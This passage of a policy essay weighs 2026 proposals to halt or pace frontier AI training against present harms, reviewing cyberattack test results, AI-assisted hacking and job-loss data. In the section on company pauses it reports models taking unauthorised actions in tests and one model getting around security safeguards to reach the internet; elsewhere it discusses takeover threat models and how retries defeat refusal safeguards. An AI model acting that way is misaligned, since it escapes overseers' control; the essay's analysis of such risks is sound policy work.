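Proponents of the mismatch argument hold that rules applied closer to the harm sacrifice fewer benefits. Supporters of a halt reply that such rules have to reach far more people. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten American frontier developers, few enough for each to have its own inspector, whereas hundreds of millions of people might misuse a chatbot, and most of them have done nothing wrong. A rule that only a handful of very rich companies have to follow seems less burdensome than the paperwork in the Texas bill.

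An order to halt training costs little to comply with when it goes to only five companies, but the benefits of the next models are still lost in full. So the argument rebuts only the part of the premise about compliance costs.

The small number of developers is also a reason to supervise them, which can be done without halting training. Amodei proposes that every frontier company give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that the evaluators can check safety practices, report incidents and examine training as well as finished models. He compares this to bank regulators placing supervisors inside a bank. A government with this access might identify a dangerous model before it is finished and halt only that one.

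Although there are only a few companies, they have not slowed down on their own. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a consensus among leading AI builders that a slowdown may soon be needed, but that no lab can slow down alone without losing out. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by pressing on whatever the others do, yet all would be better off if everyone held back. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing too. This is a good reason for a government to be involved, but not in itself a reason to choose a halt over a weaker limit that also applies to everyone.

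### Campaigners for a halt

All four replies could persuade someone who does not fear an AI takeover. But most people who want a halt do fear one, so it is worth asking how much of the case for each proposal would remain without that fear.

Without the risk of AI takeover, little would be left of the case for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues name wide-scale cyberattacks, new biological weapons, propaganda and mass surveillance among the risks. They think these could lead to unprecedented catastrophes, but that humanity "can probably survive them". Their argument rests on the danger that AI systems become able to disempower humanity for good, and a worldwide prohibition on large training runs is scaled to that danger. Someone who worried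 only about the other risks might still want a halt, but would have to show that less drastic measures would not be enough, and Scher and colleagues do not try to show this.

PauseAI, a campaign group founded in 2023, wants an international treaty to pause the training of the most powerful general AI systems until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. The group gives great weight to human extinction, but its campaign material also warns of deepfake impersonation, job losses and damage to mental health. These harms do not require a takeover, so this part of PauseAI's case can still apply when takeover is set aside. But the mismatch argument is also strongest for these harms. An abuser who makes sexual images with a tool on his own laptop, for example, can keep making them during a pause. The case for a pause is better for job losses, because a more capable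 model may be able to do work that no existing model can.

By November 2026, the well-known AI researchers Dan Hendrycks and David Krueger were both calling for a halt. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote with Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, sorts the dangers into malicious use, competitive races, accidents in organisations and rogue AI. Only rogue AI requires a system that escapes human control. The other three categories support a serious case against more capable models, but that case concerns catastrophes and rests mostly on the ceiling argument. It gives little reason to think a halt would help a parent who gets a scam call in a cloned voice.

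Krueger and other researchers have also warned that people could gradually lose influence over their institutions as AI does more of the work, even if no system seizes power. That worry depends on AI becoming much more capable and more widely used than it is today.

### The Sanders and Casar bill

On September 23, 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill that combines a permanent ban on artificial superintelligence with a temporary pause. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, defines artificial superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. The definition also covers a system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Companies that broke the rules would face a "corporate death penalty" and individuals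 up to 20 years in prison.

Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the pause would affect systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. That is ten times the threshold in the draft treaty, and companies could still train models the size of DeepSeek-V3. The pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules.

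Ending the pause when the department is ready is more sensible than the six months in the 2023 letter, because it gives the time a purpose. But a department can be ready long before banks, schools and hospitals are. The condition could also let a president who dislikes the pause shorten it by filling the department's posts quickly, or one who likes it prolong it by leaving some vacant.

The bill's sponsors argue mainly that humans could lose control of AI. A September 3 press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, presents the bill as a way to stop "AI oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control". Some of the AI company employees who endorsed the bill gave similar reasons. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes a Google DeepMind software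 engineer who thinks the present course will most likely lead to an existential catastrophe.

Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Sanders named other harms when he presented the bill to reporters, including a catastrophe on the scale of Chernobyl or a global pandemic, and dangers to democratic institutions and the financial system. None of these requires an AI to seize control. But the sponsors' summary omits job losses, deepfakes and companion chatbots, which affect far more people now.

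The bill would regulate deployment as well as training. Companies would have to submit a plan before developing an advanced system and get final approval before deploying it to the public. After the training halt, they would need a federal charter to build or sell such systems. The department would monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. Most of these rules restrict deployment, and those restrictions would remain after the halt ended. The summary contains no rule on what employers or ordinary users may do with an approved model.

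Another part of the bill could affect existing models, because it would prohibit any system that shows even one of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Reason, a libertarian magazine, quotes text that would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying such a system, even internally. The six characteristics include the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, the ability to deceive humans, and the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw the frontier models now in use, because the sponsors' press release described today's models as able to automate research, get around restrictions and hack into computers.

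This is a hostile reading, and a regulator or a court might adopt a narrower one. Casar has said the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he hopes AI will bring medical breakthroughs. If Reason is right, though, the bill avoids one of the main objections to a halt, because it would not leave the most capable existing models in use. The serious drawback is that doctors would lose those models along with criminals, and perhaps sooner, since a doctor has more reason to obey a ban on possession than a criminal with a downloaded copy.

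Even without the fear of takeover, the bill still has a purpose as a measure against weapons, cyberattacks and large accidents. It might also protect jobs more than its sponsors' arguments suggest. To replace an office worker completely, an employer would need roughly a system that matches people across a broad range of cognitive tasks. A permanent ban on such systems would limit how much office work AI could take over, whatever the reason for passing it. It would not help workers whose jobs require only a few tasks that existing models do well.

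In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on new AI data centres. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sanders' office, argues for it partly from deepfakes, surveillance and electricity bills. Companies use data centres both to train models and to run them, so limiting construction would slow the growth of use as well as training. In that respect the moratorium fits present harms better than a training halt does, but it is still very blunt for most of them, because a data centre that produces deepfakes may also produce weather forecasts. The exception is electricity bills, which the data centres themselves push up.

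By November Casar had a narrower idea, a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build better AI. He told an interviewer that it would be a priority in the new Congress and might attract Republicans. Such a bill could slow AI progress and give institutions more time, but it would otherwise do little about fraud, deepfakes or chatbots.

### Pacing without a halt

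Many people inside the AI companies want progress to be slower but do not want it to stop. Their joint letter, "Pacing the Frontier", came out on July 28, 2026. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* counted chief executives and chief scientists among the first signatories. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* gives a total of 1,224 signatories a day later and reports endorsements from OpenAI and Anthropic. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they did not ask for a slowdown to begin.

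They worry that companies may be close to automating AI research and that nobody can predict how much this would speed up progress. Someone who set takeover aside could still share this worry, because all the institutions that have to adapt would have less time. But in the letter they ask for the ability to slow down, and a government could grant that in full without preventing any of the harms people now suffer.

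Amodei goes further in his September essay, which proposes slowing the rate at which companies improve their models. He names loss of control, the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption as risks. He writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Frontier companies would begin by admitting embedded evaluators, which Anthropic committed to do whether or not its rivals followed. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, with government help where the law would otherwise hinder them. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

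In November, Amodei turned to legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier in general. He rejects a stop or a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they could not.

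The first of these reasons is an objection to a halt by democratic countries alone, and would be much weaker if China stopped too. The second also applies to slowing down, though to a lesser degree. Amodei's argument depends mostly on the third, which is the one Hendrycks, Krueger and PauseAI would dispute. He also has a commercial interest in the answer, because Anthropic earns its money from frontier models, and pacing that binds its competitors would cost it much less than a halt.

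Apart from takeover, the strongest part of Amodei's case for slowing down is cyberattacks, since companies and software owners could use the time to repair flaws. But he also writes that whether criminals can misuse a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the safeguards developers put in place and how they test them. That is an argument for controlling how companies deploy models, and it supports slowing down only because safeguards take time to build. Economic disruption is a weaker reason to slow down. Amodei lists it among the risks, but none of his five legislative principles is specifically about employment, and slower progress would protect workers only from the abilities of models that companies have not yet built.

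Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who thinks Amodei's measures are inadequate, makes a similar distinction. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he writes that safeguards on today's systems solve most of the problems in practice, "leaving the economic and social impacts". He treats deepfakes, child safety and the labelling of AI content as ordinary regulatory questions, on which he could accept federal rules that override state ones. He would leave the states free to act on frontier development. So even a strong advocate of slowing down, who fears much worse from future systems, does not base his case on these harms.

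### Anthropic's delay

*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that, alongside the November essay, Anthropic has put off pre-training its next model until at least January 2027 to address safety and security concerns. Amodei stressed that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay. The company will also try waiting 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research meant to make future models more capable.

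These are small steps, and Amodei calls the wait only a first move towards a speed limit. If Anthropic trained such a model every four months, two weeks would add at most about 12% to the cycle, and less if its researchers had other useful work to do meanwhile. The wait restricts one internal use of the model but does not require Anthropic to withhold it from customers, so a bank or a software company would get no extra warning. The delay in pre-training postpones the next model's new abilities, but customers keep the current ones.

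Anthropic and OpenAI had slowed training before, for more urgent reasons. By the start of September, Anthropic had paused some training after Claude took unauthorised actions during tests that ran without its normal cyber safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and pre-training researchers to work on safeguards. Each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its previous work. In September, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet.

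These episodes show that a company can choose to interrupt training and use the time for specific work. The companies spent the time mainly on controlling models and securing their own systems. Some of that work also protects outsiders, such as Hugging Face. The pauses were too short and too narrowly aimed to show whether a longer one would help employers, schools or banks adapt.

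## Cyberattacks: what existing models enable and what each new one adds

Cyberattacks are the best available test of whether new generations of AI widen the harm. Testers have put successive models through the same exercises, and government agencies keep track of real attacks, so what a model can do can be compared with what criminals have done. Both sides of the argument also have a lot at stake here, since Kapoor and Narayanan's concession about more capable agents and Amodei's warning about a botnet both concern hacking. (Biological misuse is a separate question and needs its own evidence.)

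### Measuring what a new model adds

A model's marginal risk is the harm people do with the model available minus the harm they would have done without it. In an invented example, criminals try to break into 1,000 firms a year, succeed at 20, and cost each victim $500,000, for a total of $10 million. If a new model lets them succeed at 30 firms, the damage rises to $15 million. The model's marginal risk is then $5 million, even if the criminals used it in every attack.

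Now suppose the new model also makes attacks so cheap that the criminals target 2,000 firms, with the same higher success rate. They break into 60, the damage is $30 million, and the marginal risk is $20 million. Most of that comes from the extra attempts, which a test of the model's skill does not measure.

A fair comparison has to give the old model and the new one the same target, budget and amount of human help. If testers give the new model ten times the computing time, that extra time could explain part of any improvement. To learn anything about real harm, testers would also need to include the safeguards a criminal would face and defenders who respond as real ones do.

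The baseline also rises over time, because once criminals can download a model as good as last year's best, the next release adds only what it can do beyond that. Each release can then look like a small step, but five successive models that each raised the damage by 20% would together multiply it by about two and a half. Someone deciding whether to release one model can reasonably consider only the damage that model adds, but someone deciding whether to halt training has to compare a world with none of the later models to a world with all of them.

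### Old weaknesses, attacked faster

The strongest evidence that existing models are enough for cyberattacks comes from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that helps British organisations protect their computers. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (NCSC, 2026), published on November 24, 2026, described a sharp increase in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers were using software that security professionals had built to test defences by letting AI agents attempt break-ins. The attackers ran it on "cheap, capable open models" or on commercial models they accessed through illegal resellers.

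According to the NCSC, none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new, and the tools let them do nothing that a typical attacker couldn't do already. The tools did make the attacks faster, more thorough and cheaper. The attackers' agents were noisy and therefore easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that this might not last. It judged that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. The attacks could still be serious. One of these tools was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October, and the FBI warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it.

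The mismatch argument applies well to cyberattacks. A training halt would not recall the downloaded models or fix any of the old weaknesses. Shutting down the resellers, a deployment restriction, might help somewhat. Ordinary security would help most, since it works whichever model the attacker has.

Still, AI-assisted attacks could rise without a rise in total attacks, because some gangs may now be using AI for work they used to do by hand. Three weeks earlier, Martin (2026) had reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that software companies were finding far more flaws than before, but that experts had not yet observed a matching rise in exploitation. If criminals were mostly switching tools, the harm AI has added so far could be small.

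New models may still matter, however. Bengio and colleagues put the leading open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones, so the open models that criminals were using in autumn 2026 may have been about as capable as the frontier models of late 2025. If every developer, including the makers of open-weight models, had stopped training in late 2025, criminals might have had to use weaker models, though it is hard to say how much weaker. The NCSC credited the attack software itself with "an uplift in capability", and a training halt would not stop anyone from improving that software.

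### A network the older model could not break

One week after the NCSC's warning, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for the British government, published the best evidence for the opposing view. AISI had been testing models' ability to attack simulated company networks. In April 2026, it had already reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete one of these attacks, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The attack has 32 steps, targets a small, weakly defended network, and would take a person an estimated 20 hours.

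The network in the new test, called Zero Energy, was much harder. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes it as having stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, and that AISI built it with the American security firm SpecterOps, with the NCSC helping to review its security architecture. The AI agents started on a machine that could reach the network but had no login for it. Their only objective was to gain administrative control of the research systems, and they worked without human help.

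EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated fault stopped the twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Although both models succeeded, the newer one cut the cost by about 60%, which matters if cheaper attacks mean more of them.

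AISI gave many reasons for caution. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection on its machines, but no security team and no AI system responded to the intrusion. One set of Windows protections was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. A setup error also let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones.

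Other limits could make the result an underestimate. AISI noted that a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guiding the agent might have improved the models' performance, and it did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. The network was also small and had no real users, cloud services or forgotten old equipment of the kind most companies have, so it is hard to know whether a typical business would be easier or harder to break into.

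The setup error casts more doubt on whether these models can break into a hardened network than on the comparison between them. GPT-5.6 Sol probably had the same head start, so the error likely doesn't explain why it failed and the others succeeded. The missing security team doesn't explain that either. On this one task, the newer models had a capability that the older one lacked.

However, a pass-or-fail test can make the improvement from one model to the next look bigger than it is. Imagine an attack with 30 stages, all of which must succeed. A model that gets through each stage 90% of the time will complete about 4% of its attempts, while one that gets through each stage 99% of the time will complete about 74%. The difference in completed attacks is still what matters to an attacker, since a partly completed attack may be worth nothing.

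Scores on separate challenges rose less abruptly, though the gains were still large. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI models, compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on attacks against real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on challenges labelled easy, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any in the most difficult category, "elite". The labels are only a rough guide to difficulty, since GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones.

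These gains are part of a longer trend. AISI tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long human experts would need. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in February 2026 AISI estimated this length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI's November 2025 estimate was 8 months. Over a year, the newer rate gives nearly a sixfold increase and the older one less than threefold.

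AISI also thinks hacking ability increasingly comes as a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. If so, a rule against training models specifically to hack would accomplish little. A developer who trains a model to program better will tend to make it better at hacking too, and would have to keep people from using that ability.

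### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

A cyberattack that relies on an unknown flaw requires finding the flaw and working out how to use it. New models may improve one of these abilities more than the other. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, treats the two separately in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), its review of the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview.

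Epoch AI found a clear jump in models' ability to exploit flaws. It combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and estimated that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. Earlier claims that the two models were equally good relied partly on an early version of Mythos Preview and partly on benchmarks so easy that both models scored near the maximum, which can hide what a new model adds. A single pass-or-fail test can have the opposite effect and exaggerate the improvement.

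The evidence on finding flaws was harder to interpret. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software, with up to $100 million of credits for using the model. At 21 notable organisations, the number of newly recorded serious flaws rose to 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI points out that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had spent as much on running them. Without a comparison at the same budget, nobody can tell how much of the increase was due to the new model.

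Older models may already have been good at finding software flaws. AISLE, a start-up, claims that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview, though recognising a flaw that somebody has already located may be easier than finding it. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library, had reportedly used several AI scanners before they tried Mythos Preview. It found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools.

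Epoch AI thinks the model's main practical advantage in finding flaws is that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges how serious a flaw is. That saves experts' time, which can matter a great deal when they have thousands of reports to check. The model may also be easier for less skilled people to use. A source quoted in Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) said it could find more "with a weaker prompt" than its predecessors could. Tests where the model works alone do not measure this part of the marginal risk.

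The review therefore supports both views, one for finding flaws and the other for exploiting them. Existing models were already useful for finding flaws, so a halt before Mythos Preview might have made little difference there. The new model added a lot to the ability to exploit them, but slowing the trend by 7 months would only have cancelled out this one jump.

### From a test result to a real break-in

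A test shows what a model can do under the testers' conditions. The actual harm also depends on other factors, such as the attacker's access to the model and the victim's defences. If one of these is the main obstacle, a model that is twice as good at hacking will not cause twice the damage.

Safeguards could make the newer model less useful to an ordinary criminal. OpenAI reports that in its own tests, where testers try to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests and the older GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. But attackers can try again. If each attempt on Astra had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made a dozen attempts would have about a two in three chance of getting through at least once. OpenAI might notice and close the account before then, and a whole attack would normally need more than one answer.

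Benchmark scores may also be a poor guide to how useful a model is in practice, for defence as well as attack. *When AI Leaves the Lab* (DSIT and NCSC, 2026), which describes using frontier models to scan the British government's public code, cautions that a model with a high score will not necessarily find and fix real vulnerabilities.

The test therefore doesn't contradict the attacks that the NCSC saw in November. The NCSC described what attackers were doing with models they could easily get, while AISI measured what the best models could do if nothing restrained them. Most criminals don't need that ability, because so many organisations neglect basic security. The summer's accidents fit this explanation. Models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests. They included some of the most capable models in the world, but Martin (2026), in *AI is set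 to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that most of them got in by basic means.

The NCSC still took new models seriously after its own November finding. It responded to the AISI test with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (NCSC, 2026), which told organisations that progress at the frontier changed their risks. That seems right. Good practice blocks familiar attacks, but Zero Energy had a good deal of it built in. OpenAI places a model in its "Critical" cyber category if, among other possibilities, it can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. Before Astra's release, the company said it could not rule out that the model belonged in that category.

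### The PHP flaws

In October 2026 many people expected attackers equipped with AI to start exploiting flaws that AI had discovered. The flaws were in PHP, a free programming language that runs some 70% of websites. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) recounts that researchers had noticed several worrying bugs in PHP in 2024, but the maintainers did not fix them because nobody could exploit them. In 2026 the security firm Calif, working with AI, showed that an attacker could.

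*PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Calif found the first of two critical flaws in August with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, during an audit that OpenAI paid for. Google's security team Wiz found both flaws independently some weeks later, using GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Argon among other tools. The flaws let an outsider run code on almost any server that used PHP. Researchers and maintainers quietly prepared fixes with the largest web hosts before the public release on October 21.

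British and EU cyber agencies advised taking systems offline, and many organisations took their websites down in the two days before the release. They did so because they feared an attack, and the shutdowns caused disruption whether or not one came.

The attacks did less damage than many had feared. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to October 17 and describes "mass activity" soon after the fixes came out. Whittaker, writing on October 30, says there was no initial wave of mass hacks. Both can be true if most attempts failed, which is plausible because the flaws were hard to exploit. But Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reports that hackers linked to China compromised 24 firewalls after striking targets in four countries, and got into a network connected to the US government. By December,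 Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was asking whether the security industry had overreacted.

OpenAI presented the episode as proof that AI can find such flaws before criminals do. That is mostly fair, and coordinated repair seems to have protected a great many servers. But the early attacks suggest that some skilled attackers either stole the details or found the flaws themselves. Whittaker thinks defenders were lucky that these flaws were hard to exploit, and that the next ones may be easier.

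GPT-5.6 Sol, the model Calif used, failed every run on Zero Energy, yet it helped experts find one of the most serious flaws in years. A model's failure to complete a whole attack alone is therefore a poor guide to what skilled people can do with it. Calif said it had used only generally available models, and that knowing PHP's history had mattered more than the model. A halt that began in August would not have prevented the discovery or the attacks.

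Over a longer period, the episode supports a halt more strongly. In 2024 experts considered these bugs safe enough to leave alone, but two years later they were an emergency. Part of that change is due to Calif's skill, and part is probably due to better models. If so, later models may turn other tolerated bugs into emergencies.

### Whether a halt would favour attackers or defenders

After a halt, attackers and defenders would both keep the models they have. Whether the halt would hurt attackers or defenders more depends on who benefits from AI now and who would have gained more from the next model.

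David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September that AI favours attackers for now, because autonomous defensive systems are not yet reliable enough for defenders to use AI as freely. An attacker whose agent makes a mistake can try elsewhere, but a hospital whose defensive agent shuts down the wrong machine may harm its patients. If Chismon is right, a halt would give defenders time to learn to use current models safely without facing stronger attacks. But if the unreliability comes from the models themselves and only better ones would fix it, a halt would hold defenders back.

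A halt might also let defenders catch up on repairs. Suppose each generation of models makes another 1,000 serious flaws findable in some widely used software, and its maintainers can fix 150 a month. If a new generation arrives every four months, they fix 600 flaws per generation and fall another 400 behind. If training stops, they can clear a backlog of 1,000 in about seven months, after which attackers with the same models have little left to find. The experience with curl suggests this can happen, since earlier tools had left Mythos Preview almost nothing to discover.

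Most software has less attentive owners than curl. The PHP Foundation receives more and more bug reports, while its number of contributors stays about the same. Arghire notes that many servers run outdated versions of PHP, and Whittaker expects repairs to continue for a long time. Maintainers of the Linux kernel, however, fixed more than a thousand flaws in a single month. A halt would help those who can already repair quickly more than owners who never install the fixes. It would also deny all of them any time the next model might have saved them on false alarms.

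Which developers a halt covers may matter more than any of this. Defenders have had a lead partly because developers gave some of them the best models first, while the typical criminal used open models that were months behind. A halt that bound only the leading American companies would hold back defenders more than attackers, because the makers of open-weight models could catch up and the defenders' lead would shrink or disappear. Hackers working for a state that had not agreed to stop might overtake the defenders. If the halt also bound the developers behind the leaders, defenders would keep their lead, and any flaws they fixed during the halt would stay fixed.

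## Jobs: whether losses follow new models or wider use of existing ones

Employers usually take longer than attackers to benefit from a better model, because they have to reorganise other people's work first. Job losses therefore depend on two shares that can grow at different speeds. The first is the share of tasks that AI can do, which rises when developers build better models, and the second is the share of those tasks for which firms use AI instead of people. A training halt limits the first share, but the second can keep rising.

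### Capability multiplied by adoption

To see how the two causes combine, suppose existing models could do 40% of all tasks and firms have automated 15% of those. AI would then have displaced people from 6% of all tasks (40% × 15%).

| Illustrative case | Tasks AI can do | Share of those that firms automate | Tasks displaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 40% | 15% | 6% |
| Better models, same use | 60% | 15% | 9% |
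| Same models, wider use | 40% | 60% | 24% |
| Better models, wider use | 60% | 60% | 36% |

If firms come to automate 60% of the tasks that current models can do, displacement rises from 6% to 24% without any new model. If better models can also do 60% of all tasks, it rises to 36%. A halt that started today would prevent only the last 12 points of that 30-point rise.

A halt would help workers less early on than later. Better models would add only 3 points while firms automate 15% of what is possible, but would add 12 points once firms automate 60%.

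All this assumes that firms would reach 60% adoption with or without better models, which may be wrong. A company might refuse to let a model handle its complaints if it gets one in twenty wrong, but accept one that gets one in a thousand wrong. If adoption would stall at 30% with today's models, a halt would hold displacement at 12%, preventing 24 of the 30 points of increase. The effect of a halt on jobs depends heavily on whether new models also make firms more willing to use AI.

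According to *Anthropic's Own Research Maps AI Job Displacement*, Anthropic researchers Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory put the theoretical exposure of computer and mathematical work to AI at 94%, but found only 33% in people's actual use of Claude. Usage could nearly triple before it reached that ceiling, so the capability overhang is large. But Claude is only one company's product, and AI may not be able to take over every task it can help with.

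The multiplication also leaves out several effects. Displacing a task does not necessarily eliminate a job, since the employer may still need someone for the rest of the work. Demand can also grow. If a firm needs 24% less labour for each sale, but lower prices bring it 20% more sales, it needs about 91% of its old staff. With about a third more sales, it needs all of them. People may also get new tasks, such as checking what AI has written, and some of the damage may come as lower wages rather than lost jobs.

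### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most closely watched evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed a fixed set of American firms from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, the firms employed between 3.5 and 5 million people in any month. The researchers ranked occupations by how easily language models could automate their tasks, then tracked how employment had changed since ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

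There were no widespread job losses in the sample. Employment rose by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, it fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of young workers in the other occupations. This gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

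Most of the change comes from firms hiring fewer young people, and little comes from people leaving. The change is concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them. Employment is flat or rising in occupations where people mainly use AI to help with their own work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI is the cause. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys.

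*What is really happening to jobs?*, a review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), raises another problem with the timing. Entry-level hiring in occupations exposed to AI declined markedly around 2022, when models could do very little. The US Federal Reserve had begun raising interest rates that March, and two papers find that hiring in these occupations started falling after that but before ChatGPT's release. Remote work may also have discouraged firms from hiring novices, because people learn a job more slowly outside the office. When Brynjolfsson and his co-authors controlled for such factors, the decline among entry-level workers became notable only in 2024. SIEPR finds a direct effect of AI more plausible from then on, because models were better and more firms were using them.

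Interest rates are a poor explanation for what happened afterwards. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that the gap kept widening through mid-2026, long after rates had peaked.

Other data are mixed. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) cites a study of online job postings in 110 economies, which found a relative decline in exposed occupations after ChatGPT's release but no significantly stronger decline for junior jobs than for senior ones. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* linked surveys of Danish employers and workers to official records. It found no detectable effect on earnings, even though most employers in exposed occupations had started chatbot projects within two years. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) reports that the European Central Bank and the OECD attribute most of the weakness in youth employment to a cooling economy and a long-running skills mismatch.

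In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if pre-pandemic growth had continued. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers name interest rates and the reversal of pandemic hiring as other possible causes. The estimate assumes that the trend from 2005 to 2019 would have continued, but it might have ended anyway.

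AI has probably reduced entry-level hiring in some occupations, but nobody knows by how much. Brookings warns that results can depend on which measure of AI exposure researchers use, and that exposed occupations also differ from others in other ways, such as how much firms over-hired during the pandemic.

It is even harder to tell whether new models or wider use would be responsible. New models came out and use spread over the same years, so either could produce a steadily widening gap. The payroll study's main ranking of occupations relies on ratings made with GPT-4, so the young workers who fell behind are in jobs that already looked exposed several model generations ago. That is some reason to suspect wider use, but later models may also be better at those same jobs.

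### Call centres

Call centres show a clearer decline. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, an October 2026 report by the workforce data company Revelio Labs, puts worldwide employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Of the company's 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the eight most recent show headcount lower than a year earlier.

Revelio Labs also compared call centres with other office work in middle-income countries. The two grew together until ChatGPT appeared. After that, call centres stalled or shrank while other white-collar work kept growing. A general slump in office jobs therefore does not explain the decline, but the comparison cannot rule out causes specific to call centres, such as customers solving more problems on a company's website.

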